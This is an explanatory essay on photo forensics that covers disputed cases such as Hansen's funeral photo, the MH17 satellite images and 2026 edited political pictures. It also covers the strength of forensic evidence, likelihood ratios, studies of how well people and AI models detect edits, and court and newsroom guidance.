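| Size differs from the camera's own | Somebody cropped or scaled it | Shrinking for the web |
| Several conversions from raw files, on different dates | Typical of a splice from two sources | One raw file developed more than once |
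| Last save the day after the jury finished | Part of a long reworking | Export for the contest's website |
| People in the middle brighter under ELA | Splices or touch-ups | Local brightening |
| Light on the faces doesn't match the sun | People taken from other exposures | Light reflected from walls, then brightened |

Krawetz relied mainly on the photo's save history, which began with a conversion on the day of the funeral. According to Imaging Resource's *Was winning photo faked with Photoshop?* (2013), he took later entries to mean that Hansen had added two more raw images on 4 January 2013, shortly before the contest deadline. He proposed that Hansen had taken a series of photos, found the people too dark against the sun, and combined several so that their faces were visible. The website ExtremeTech went further and concluded that the picture was "almost certainly a composite of three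 different photos", as quoted by the public radio station WVTF (2013).

Hansen replied that he had developed a single raw file several times at different densities and layered the versions. A raw file records a wider range of brightness than a JPEG can show, so a photographer can make one version for the sky and a lighter one for the faces. Converting each version separately leaves several conversion records, as combining separate photographs would, so an analyst cannot tell the two methods apart from the save history alone.

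Only the raw file could settle the question. BuzzFeed News' *World Press Photo Winner Accused Of Photoshop Fakery* reports that Hansen said he had forgotten to bring it to the award ceremony, which did not help his case. World Press Photo then gave the file to outside experts. Hany Farid and Kevin Connor, who worked for the forensics company Fourandsix, found that Hansen had retouched colour and tone, overall and in particular areas, but saw no evidence of significant manipulation beyond that. Fstoppers' *Is World Press Photo Photoshopped?* reports that the review also rejected Krawetz's arguments based on the save history, ELA and the shadows.

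Eduard de Kam, of a Dutch institute for digital photography, compared the prize-winning JPEG with the raw file and found every pixel in exactly the same place. People in a moving procession shift between exposures, so a face taken from another frame would not have lined up with the raw file. De Kam therefore ruled out a composite, but he agreed that Hansen had made some areas lighter and others darker.

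Krawetz wrote that Hansen's explanation was "exactly what I have been saying", because layering several versions of one picture makes a composite. He also said that he still could not rule out splicing between similar images with the data he had. But he had originally said that the photographer combined several pictures, and de Kam's comparison contradicts that. Both sides agreed that the image was heavily toned and layered, but they disagreed about whether any content came from a second exposure, and Krawetz was wrong on that point. The traces he found were real, but they were consistent with both accounts.

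The raw file could not show whether so much toning was acceptable. The contest allowed only retouching that met the industry's "currently accepted standards", which left the decision to the jury. 1854 Photography's *World Press Photo controversy* reported 17,000 Facebook shares for the ExtremeTech article that made the accusation and 130 for World Press Photo's clarification.

### Russia's satellite pictures and MH17

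A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed all 298 people aboard. Four days later Russia's Ministry of Defence published six satellite pictures to support its claim that Ukrainian forces had missile launchers in range. Picture 4, dated 17 July, supposedly showed that a Buk launcher had left a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk. Picture 5, also dated 17 July, showed two launchers in a field.

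Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) concluded that the ministry had falsified the dates and that somebody had modified the pictures with Photoshop CS5. The metadata of Picture 4 named that program. But the ministry had presented the picture as a labelled slide, shrunk to 900 by 600 pixels, so a trace of editing software was unsurprising.

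Using ELA, Bellingcat marked five areas of Picture 4 with different error levels. It dismissed the labels, a strip along the bottom and an overexposed cloud on the left as harmless, but could not explain the difference between the centre and the cloud on the right. A Google Earth picture of a similar cloud showed no such difference, so Bellingcat judged it highly likely that somebody had added the right-hand cloud. This comparison is weak support because it used only one picture, with its own compression history, and bright, smooth areas often stand out under ELA without any editing.

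Jens Kriese, a professional image analyst, told Der Spiegel that error level analysis (ELA) was subjective and that Bellingcat was doing "nothing more than reading tea leaves". Krawetz, who runs FotoForensics, the site Bellingcat had used, also rejected Bellingcat's conclusions, according to *Betreiber von distanziert sich von Bellingcats Analyse* (2015), a post on a German-language blog hostile to Bellingcat. Yet Bellingcat's stated rule for reading an ELA map is the one in the opening paragraph of the FotoForensics tutorial.

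Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016), arms-control researchers writing on the Arms Control Wonk blog, repeated the test with Tungstène, a professional forensics program. Its filters for quantization, compression and noise picked out the centre and the two clouds, the same three regions as the ELA map. The researchers called the left-hand cloud almost certainly altered or added, and the right-hand one more than likely altered. Of the two clouds, Bellingcat had considered only the right-hand one suspicious. The two teams used copies from different Russian government websites, which may account for part of the disagreement. The disagreement still shows how little analysts can learn from the regions alone about what somebody did to them.

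The agreement between the three filters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an overexposed white cloud has almost no noise or fine detail and would stand out in all of them for the same reason. Dill and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with a fourth filter, which searches for copied pixels and may have matched parts of the cloud only because they were so white.

Under the noise filter, the launchers in Picture 5 looked more like the added labels than like the field. The researchers thought somebody might have pasted the launchers in, or merely sharpened them. The Russian ministry had said it blurred the field to hide the satellite's resolution, and blurring the ground but not the vehicles could produce much the same contrast. The team could not say precisely what had happened to the pictures without the unaltered originals, which it asked Russia to provide.

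Krawetz attacked this report too, and *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (Parry, 2016) quotes him calling it "outright fraud". Parry wrote for Consortium News, an outlet openly sceptical of the case against Russia. Dill and colleagues published their results filter by filter so that other users of the software could repeat them, which makes fraud an unconvincing charge and overconfidence a fairer one.

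Bellingcat's first report also contained better evidence, a comparison of the ministry's pictures with dated Google Earth images of the same base, in which the vegetation changes over time. According to DW's *Fake MH17 satellite pics*, this placed Picture 4 between 1 and 18 June 2014, about a month before its stated date. Anyone with the archive can repeat the comparison, and it still works however many times the slide has been resaved.

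The launchers in Picture 5 do not appear to fit the angle from which the satellite would have seen them, according to an analysis by Marco Langbroek, who tracks satellites. A reader quoted the analysis in a comment under the post by Dill and colleagues. From the satellite's position, the camera could only have seen the site obliquely, from a westerly direction and at 45 to 57.5 degrees above the horizontal. Langbroek also presented this work to the Dutch parliament.

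The case for a different launcher rested on ordinary photographs and did not require ELA. Bellingcat's *MH17*, published in October 2015, traced a Buk through separatist-held territory by matching pictures and social media posts to places. Paris Match had dated its images of the launcher on a red truck in Donetsk to about 11:00 am on 17 July. A blogger's analysis of the shadows suggested 10:00 to 10:15, and local posts put the launcher in the city after 9:40.

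### Zawahiri's studio

Nobody has checked Krawetz's analysis of al-Qaeda's videos in a comparable way. He argued that Ayman al-Zawahiri had filmed himself in front of a plain screen and that somebody had replaced the screen with a picture, a technique called chroma key. In a frame from the September 2006 video, the ELA map showed a sharp change between Zawahiri and the office behind him. Chroma-key software selects pixels by hue and ignores brightness, so Krawetz expected the colour channels along the join to have different error levels, and found that they did. He also put the other changes in chronological order, with the banner text among the earliest and the logo of IntelCenter, a terrorism-monitoring group, among the last.

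Krawetz made a similar case about a July 2006 video in which Zawahiri seemed to sit in a television studio. The scaffolding in the background had a reflection above it but no shadow below. Principal component analysis suggested at least six layers, and wavelet analysis suggested six. A ring of light fell on both Zawahiri and the background. Because the lit patch behind him was only slightly larger than the one on him, Krawetz estimated that the screen was no more than two feet behind him.

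The count of six has some support, because two methods gave the same number and the picture visibly contains several separate portraits and a logo. But both methods had also found layers in Walski's picture, where the wavelet result was badly wrong. A strongly contrasting outline can also produce a sharp change around a person. The sources were video frames, which had been compressed as video before they were saved as JPEGs, so ELA's assumptions were already doubtful.

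The easiest finding to check concerns a portrait on the studio wall of Mohammad Atta, one of the 11 September hijackers. Krawetz matched it to a photograph that the US government had published as an exhibit. Somebody had apparently shrunk and skewed the photograph and removed the exhibit tag. The match is good evidence of where the portrait came from, but it doesn't prove that the portrait was added digitally, because a producer could have hung a print on a real wall.

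A third piece of evidence was a reconstruction. After readers suggested that the September office was computer-generated, the graphics specialist Spencer Lindsay built a similar room in a few hours. Krawetz considered this strong support, but it shows only that al-Qaeda could easily have made such a background. The unedited footage could settle the question, as Hansen's raw file did in his case, but nobody outside the group is known to have it.

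### Who took "Napalm Girl"?

A photograph's authorship can remain in dispute even when nobody claims the image was altered. The Associated Press credits the 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam to Nick Út. In January 2025 the documentary *The Stringer* used visual analysis by the Paris research group Index to argue that the photographer may have been Nguyễn Thành Nghệ, a freelancer.

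World Press Photo suspended the credit for its 1973 Photo of the Year because it considered the doubt too great. Its director, Joumana El Zein Khoury, admits in *About the making of the 1973 World Press Photo of the Year* (2025) to having wanted a quick decision at first. The Associated Press kept the credit because the case fell short of the "definitive evidence" it requires for a change, according to Digital Camera World's *The Napalm Girl saga continues*. The two decisions are compatible, since World Press Photo asked whether the credit was doubtful and the Associated Press asked whether somebody had disproved it.

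### Edited pictures in 2026

In January 2026 the White House's X account posted a picture that showed the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest in Minnesota. Detecting the edit took almost no analysis, because the account of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had already posted the original (Fortune, 2026). In that version her face was calm and expressionless, and the White House post followed about half an hour later, according to AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) reports that the deputy communications director indirectly acknowledged the change. The public original and the acknowledgement make this case about as certain as Walski's.

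Fact-checkers had no original for a picture that showed Donald Trump bowing to Xi Jinping as they shook hands in Beijing in May 2026. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, reports that a check of live footage from the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, Reuters and the Associated Press showed Trump getting out of the car, walking over and shaking hands without bowing. Continuous footage is much stronger evidence than a failed search for the picture, because it shows what happened at that moment.

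The picture that Trump himself posted on 24 September 2026 is harder to judge. It shows him saluting beside Xi at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland as a military jet passes overhead, with a woman resembling his aide Natalie Harp in the background. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* compared it with footage of the welcome, which shows both first ladies, who are missing from the picture. ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026) notes that Trump's expression slipped when the jet flew over but is stoic in the picture, and reports that experts assume somebody used AI.

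Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, compared the posted picture with a news photograph by Brendan Smialowski of AFP and found several details that did not match. Comic Sands' *Trump Dragged After Sharing Photo With MAGA Official's Face Seemingly Edited* (2026) identifies the woman in the genuine scene as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, whose face somebody had apparently changed to look like Harp's.

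Some of these differences are stronger evidence than others. A crop or a different camera position could leave out the first ladies, as The Jerusalem Post acknowledges, and an expression can change within a second. It is much harder to explain, without an edit, why a figure standing where Crowley stood has another woman's face. Identifying that face as Harp's is only a judgment that the two look alike.

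Pixel evidence has contributed little to the public case. gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026) mentions inconsistent lighting, skin tones and edges, but names no expert and no test. It also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed whether the editor used generative AI or ordinary compositing software. The comparison with Smialowski's photograph does not depend on which was used. As of 25 September, neither Trump nor the White House had commented on the picture.

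## How much a forensic finding proves

In the dispute over Paul Hansen's funeral photograph, Krawetz found real traces of processing but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Mistakes like this are easy to make because people use "fake" for findings of very different strength.

Suppose a driver sends an insurer a photo of a dented door and says it came straight from a phone. A bright patch around the dent on an ELA map is an anomaly, a difference from the surroundings that the analyst can't yet explain. Photoshop quantization tables in the file are an inconsistency, because they show that the photo didn't come straight from the phone, though the driver may only have cropped it before emailing it. If the phone's backup contains the same photograph with an undamaged door, somebody added the dent. This proves deceptive alteration because the claim depends on the dent.

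Most pixel tests detect anomalies. Metadata, quantization tables and digital signatures can reveal an inconsistency with an image's stated origin, but only if someone has stated one. Proving deceptive alteration usually requires the original, an earlier copy or an admission, as in the cases of Brian Walski's composite and the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

### Testing whether a file is camera-original

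One sign of a resave refutes the claim that a file is camera-original, but no number of clean results can confirm it. FotoForensics' *Common Analysis Mistakes* therefore advises analysts to test that claim rather than their suspicion that somebody modified the picture. An analyst who refutes it must still find out whether somebody resized the picture, stripped its metadata or changed what it shows.

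The tutorial describes five common mistakes:

1. Asking the wrong question. ELA shows how compression varies across a picture, which is a different question from whether the scene is real.
2. Forcing an answer. A white line around a person's hair on an ELA map could mean that somebody pasted in the head. It could also come from sharpening, from an edit to the background, or from dark hair against a bright wall.
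3. Ignoring size and quality. The tutorial compares a resave to light rain on footprints, and a tiny, low-quality copy to a sandy beach during a hurricane.
4. Modifying the evidence. People enlarge a picture, brighten it or draw red circles on it before sending it to an analyst, which damages the traces the analyst needs.
5. Working from a screenshot. Printing and scanning a photo, or taking a frame from a video, causes similar damage.

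The tutorial warns against drawing a conclusion from a single test, except in extreme cases such as a region that ELA strongly marks as different. But nobody has measured how large the difference must be to justify that exception. The clearest difference on the ELA map of Walski's composite, between the sky and the people, came from recolouring.

FotoForensics accepts "inconclusive" as a proper answer. It also points out that poor quality can be informative. For example, a tiny, heavily compressed file is inconsistent with the claim that a picture came directly from an official source.

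### What the 2007 blind test measured

The best-documented score for Krawetz's methods comes from a blind test by the US Defense Cyber Crime Center. Krawetz sorted 39 of the 45 known pictures correctly and called no real one generated. He gives the totals as 25 real and 20 generated in his text, but as 19 and 26 in his table. The text's totals are probably a mix-up, because they match the numbers he classified as real and generated. If the table is right, six of the 25 pictures he called real were generated, so his verdict of "real" was wrong about a quarter of the time.

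The score leaves out six other pictures whose status the Center did not specify. Krawetz classified all six as generated or enhanced, so if any of them was an untouched photograph, he made a false accusation.

He also marked six pictures as difficult and gave low-confidence verdicts on them. All six were generated, and he called four of them real. He made only two mistakes on the other 39, so his low confidence was a good indicator of where he was likely to be wrong.

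The test does not measure how well he could find local edits. An analyst can find evidence of rendering anywhere in a fully rendered picture, whereas a pasted object may occupy a few percent of a genuine one. Under the Center's definition, a photograph with an object removed from the background would have counted as real, so an analyst who missed the edit would have been marked correct.

### How well people judge by eye

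Most people who see a questioned picture have only their eyes to rely on. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed 707 people ten photos each, half of them altered in GIMP by smoothing skin, adding or removing objects, bending buildings or changing shadows. Participants judged 66 percent of the photos correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. On a grid of nine boxes, they located 45 percent of the alterations, compared with 24 percent for random clicks.

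A second experiment, with 659 people and new photos, required everyone to point to a suspicious area even if they thought the photo was genuine. They classified 62 percent of the photos correctly and located 56 percent of the alterations, compared with the 17 percent that random clicks would have found. The researchers concluded that people are better at finding an alteration than at deciding whether there is one. But participants judged only 58 percent of the untouched photos genuine, down from 72 percent in the first experiment. The change of photos may explain the drop, but being told to look for an edit may also have made people more suspicious.

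AI editing has made the task harder. Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark*, asked 42 people to judge 1,000 pictures, half of them inpainted, and to draw a box around anything suspicious. About two thirds of the judgments were correct. The researchers classed edits as most deceptive if GPT-4o mistook them for the original or could not tell the two apart. Only 35 percent of the judgments on these edits were correct.

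In a user study for *CannyEdit* (2025), an image-editing tool, people experienced with AI images were no better than general users at spotting edits. Participants saw a real photo beside an edited one and chose which was edited. The 96 general users were right 49 percent of the time, and the 41 people with training or experience in AI imagery were right 42 percent of the time. The tool's developers ran the study and had an interest in this result, and the experienced participants were not forensic examiners.

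Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, suggests that people often miss edits even when they look at them. Deng used webcams to track the eyes of 59 people as they viewed photos, some of which had one object replaced using the image generator FLUX.1. Participants looked at the altered area in 81 percent of the altered pictures but judged only about 49 percent of these pictures correctly. An implausible replacement, such as a toaster where a dog had been, roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with a plausible one, such as a cat. Webcam tracking is imprecise and the sample was small, but the finding is consistent with people's difficulty in spotting forgeries, since forgers normally want a plausible result.

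People also struggle with wholly generated pictures. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on the sort of photos that appear in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts. The participants were right 64.8 percent of the time, but did no better than chance on pictures from the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max. The fastest fifth of the answers were 72 percent correct and the slowest fifth 61 percent, though this may only mean that people spend longer on hard pictures.

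In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested whether training helps analysts tell generated pictures from real photos. They showed 32 US intelligence analysts 40 pictures, gave them a 30-minute course on the typical flaws of generated pictures, and showed them another 40. They report that scores rose 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72 percent, and attribute the gain to better recognition of real photos.

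The study's own figures support a smaller gain. Some analysts saw one set of pictures before the course and the other set after it, and the rest saw them in the opposite order. The fair comparison is therefore between trained and untrained analysts on the same set, and the regression results imply these scores:

| | Without training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

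This is a gain of 5 or 6 points. The same calculation gives about 8 points on generated pictures and 3 on real ones, the reverse of the study's conclusion. The 9-point figure comes from a term in the statistical model that, in this design, reflects how much easier set A was than set B.

Before the course, analysts with more than a year of experience in digital forensics scored 73.9 percent, no better than those with less than a year (74.5 percent). Analysts with no such experience scored 62.7 percent. Each group had only about ten people, and the pictures were either real or wholly generated, so the study didn't measure how well professionals find edits to part of a photograph.

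### What a flag is worth

A tool's accuracy alone does not tell an analyst how far to trust one of its flags. That also depends on how common edited pictures are among those it checks. Suppose a newsroom tests 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are edited. The tool catches 80 percent of the edited ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 80 | 20 | 100 |
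| Not edited | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged pictures are edited, or 47 percent, so a flag from this tool is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A clean result is more reliable, since only 20 of the 830 unflagged pictures are edited, or 2.4 percent. That is mostly because edited pictures are uncommon, making up 100 of the 1,000 tested.

If half of the pictures are edited, 89 percent of the tool's flags are right, but if one in a hundred is edited, only about 7 percent are. The tool is therefore much more useful for checking pictures that somebody already has reason to doubt than for screening everything that arrives in a newsroom's inbox.

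The calculation is shorter with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = chance of a flag if edited ÷ chance of a flag if not edited = 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Before the test, the odds that a picture is edited are 1 to 9. If the test flags the picture, the odds rise to 8 to 9, a probability of 47 percent.

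How certain someone needs to be depends on what they will do with the answer. An accusation of forgery requires much stronger evidence than a precaution does. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, somebody posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues recount that Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, which delayed 32 services. Stopping them was sensible even if the picture was doubtful, because ignoring a real one could have led to a derailment.

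### Tests that share a cause

A second flag from an independent test with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 9, or a probability of 88 percent. The tests are independent if a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely.

Tests that respond to the same trace fail this condition. Suppose a clerk highlights a line on a genuine scanned invoice and saves the file again. ELA, JPEG ghosts, a double-compression map and CAT-Net could all mark the highlighted line, because they all react to differences in compression. An analyst who treated them as four independent tests would multiply the odds by 8 four times and report 99.8 percent certainty. If the four always flag the same pictures, the other three add no information to the first, and the correct figure is still 47 percent.

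Tan and colleagues measured how often four AI models that interpret pictures (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) missed the same AI-generated pictures. On average, a model missed 56 percent of them. If the models' mistakes had been independent, all four would have missed the same 10 percent or so, but they all missed the same 39 percent. The main reason is that some generators were hard for every model. The models caught nearly everything from Qwen-Image-Plus and very little from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

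People's mistakes overlapped much less with the models' mistakes. On 18.8 percent of all pictures, most of the people were right and most of the models were wrong. The reverse was true on 10.4 percent, and most of both groups were wrong on another 15.2 percent.

A forensic finding gains real support from evidence with a different cause, such as a shadow that points the wrong way or an earlier copy with different content. Neither depends on how anyone saved the file. In the MH17 case, the vegetation in dated satellite pictures supported Bellingcat's conclusion better than running more filters on the same slide would have.

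### Guidance for examiners and courts

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends likelihood ratios in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting. An examiner considers at least two competing accounts, usually the prosecution's and the defence's, and reports how much more probable the findings are under one than under the other. The examiner does not report the probability that the picture is fake, because that also depends on the other evidence in the case, which the court has to weigh. On the guideline's example scale, a ratio between 2 and 10 is weak support, the lowest level of support, and the tool in the worked example would fall there.

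This approach would have helped in Hansen's case. The photo's save history is about as likely under Hansen's account as under Krawetz's, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the trace cannot help anyone decide between them, however clear it is. But calculating a ratio requires known error rates, and Hany Farid's main complaint about ELA was that nobody knew them.

American guidance focuses on separating questions about the file, the scene and admissibility in court. OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, notes in a draft guide that a hash can show that a copy is identical to its source file, but not that the scene was genuine. The draft treats detecting staged scenes as interpreting the picture's content. SWGIT's *Best Practices for Image Authentication*, older guidance from a now-closed working group, distinguishes an examiner's work from legal authentication, the step a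 party must take before a court admits evidence.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) publishes the current equivalent, *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025). Experts write SWGDE's documents by consensus, and the group gives no warranty for them. In a separate document on courtroom challenges, SWGDE writes that examiners need enough training and experience in image science to form conclusions in the field they give an opinion on.

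US courts can admit a photograph without any forensic test. Nightingale and colleagues explain that under the Federal Rules of Evidence a witness can confirm that a photo is fair and accurate, and the photographer does not have to testify. A witness who does not notice an alteration can honestly confirm an altered photo. Judges can still reject a fake. Tan and colleagues mention a California court that refused an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised the party that submitted it.

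As of December 2026, the Federal Rules of Evidence contain no provision specifically about AI-generated pictures. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated output offered without an expert. The rule could cover a detector's score, but it would not help a judge decide whether a disputed photo is genuine. Under the normal timetable, it cannot take effect before December 2027.

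The committee that drafted Rule 707 also drafted a rule on suspected deepfakes, but held it back when Rule 707 was published. Under that draft, a party who calls a picture fabricated would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the picture was more likely genuine than not. Without the first step, anyone could force an opponent to defend every photograph.

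### How newsroom tools state uncertainty

Many detectors give a percentage, such as "85% human", or a plain yes or no. Two members of the human rights organisation WITNESS explain in GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year* that these results are hard to interpret without knowing which pictures the tool was trained on and when it was last updated. The two tested a sample of detectors in February 2024, using AI to replace a car with a tank in a real photo of Ukrainian refugees. A detector rated the result as not likely to be AI-generated. The tools have changed since, but readers will probably still take "85% human" as the chance that a photo is genuine. That chance also depends on how common fakes are among the pictures people submit, which the tool cannot measure.

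Image Whisperer, a verification tool by the investigator Henk van Ess that left its test phase in June 2026, gives its verdict as one of four colours. Red means AI-generated, orange means uncertain, green means "authentic characteristics", a more careful label than "real", and blue means that a person needs to look at the image. Fixed rules turn the results of 44 checks into the verdict. A language model writes an explanation, and the software removes any advice that contradicts the verdict. If nothing visible supports a location, the tool gives it as unknown. Its own description presents it as a helper, not a judge.

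It guards against errors by changing a verdict only when another independent check agrees. How well this works depends on how independent the checks are. Nebioglu and colleagues tested two of the outside services it uses, Hive and Sightengine. Both missed about nine in ten edited pictures once somebody had restored the original background, so their agreement that such a picture is genuine is weak evidence.

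A chatbot's stated confidence is a worse guide than any of these labels. Tan and colleagues asked people and AI models to judge whether pictures were real or generated and to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. People were right 82 percent of the time at the highest level and much less often at low levels. GPT-5.1 was right 65 percent of the time at level 5 but only 29 percent at level 7. This is partly because it usually answered "real" with high confidence, though six of every seven pictures were generated.

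### Genuine pictures dismissed as fake

Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment rejected 35.8 percent of the real photographs and 51.3 percent of the real receipts. In their comments on the receipts, they mentioned creases that did not join up, warped paper and badly aligned text, all of which are normal on a crumpled till receipt. They were looking closely, but they didn't know what a genuine receipt looks like in a photograph. Telling people to watch for strange text would probably make them reject even more real receipts.

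People mistake some genuine photos for AI images much more often than others. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 74 percent of real photographs overall, but the figure for individual photos ranged from 28 to 92 percent.

AI models can also mistake real photos for fakes, though how often depends on the test. None of the four models that Tan and colleagues tested rejected any of the 200 real photos. In the Tow Center's test of chatbots on news photographs, every model called at least one genuine picture AI-generated.

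A WITNESS article for GIJN describes plausible deniability as the biggest threat from generative AI, because anyone can now claim that a real recording is a deepfake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and several news organisations had filmed them.

A person who wants to dismiss a genuine photo can nearly always find an anomaly in it, because phones automatically blur backgrounds, merge exposures and sharpen edges. A clean forensic report is weak evidence against such a claim, since it only shows that the analyst found nothing. The camera's raw file was much stronger evidence in Hansen's case, as was other people's footage of the same event in the case of the Detroit crowd.
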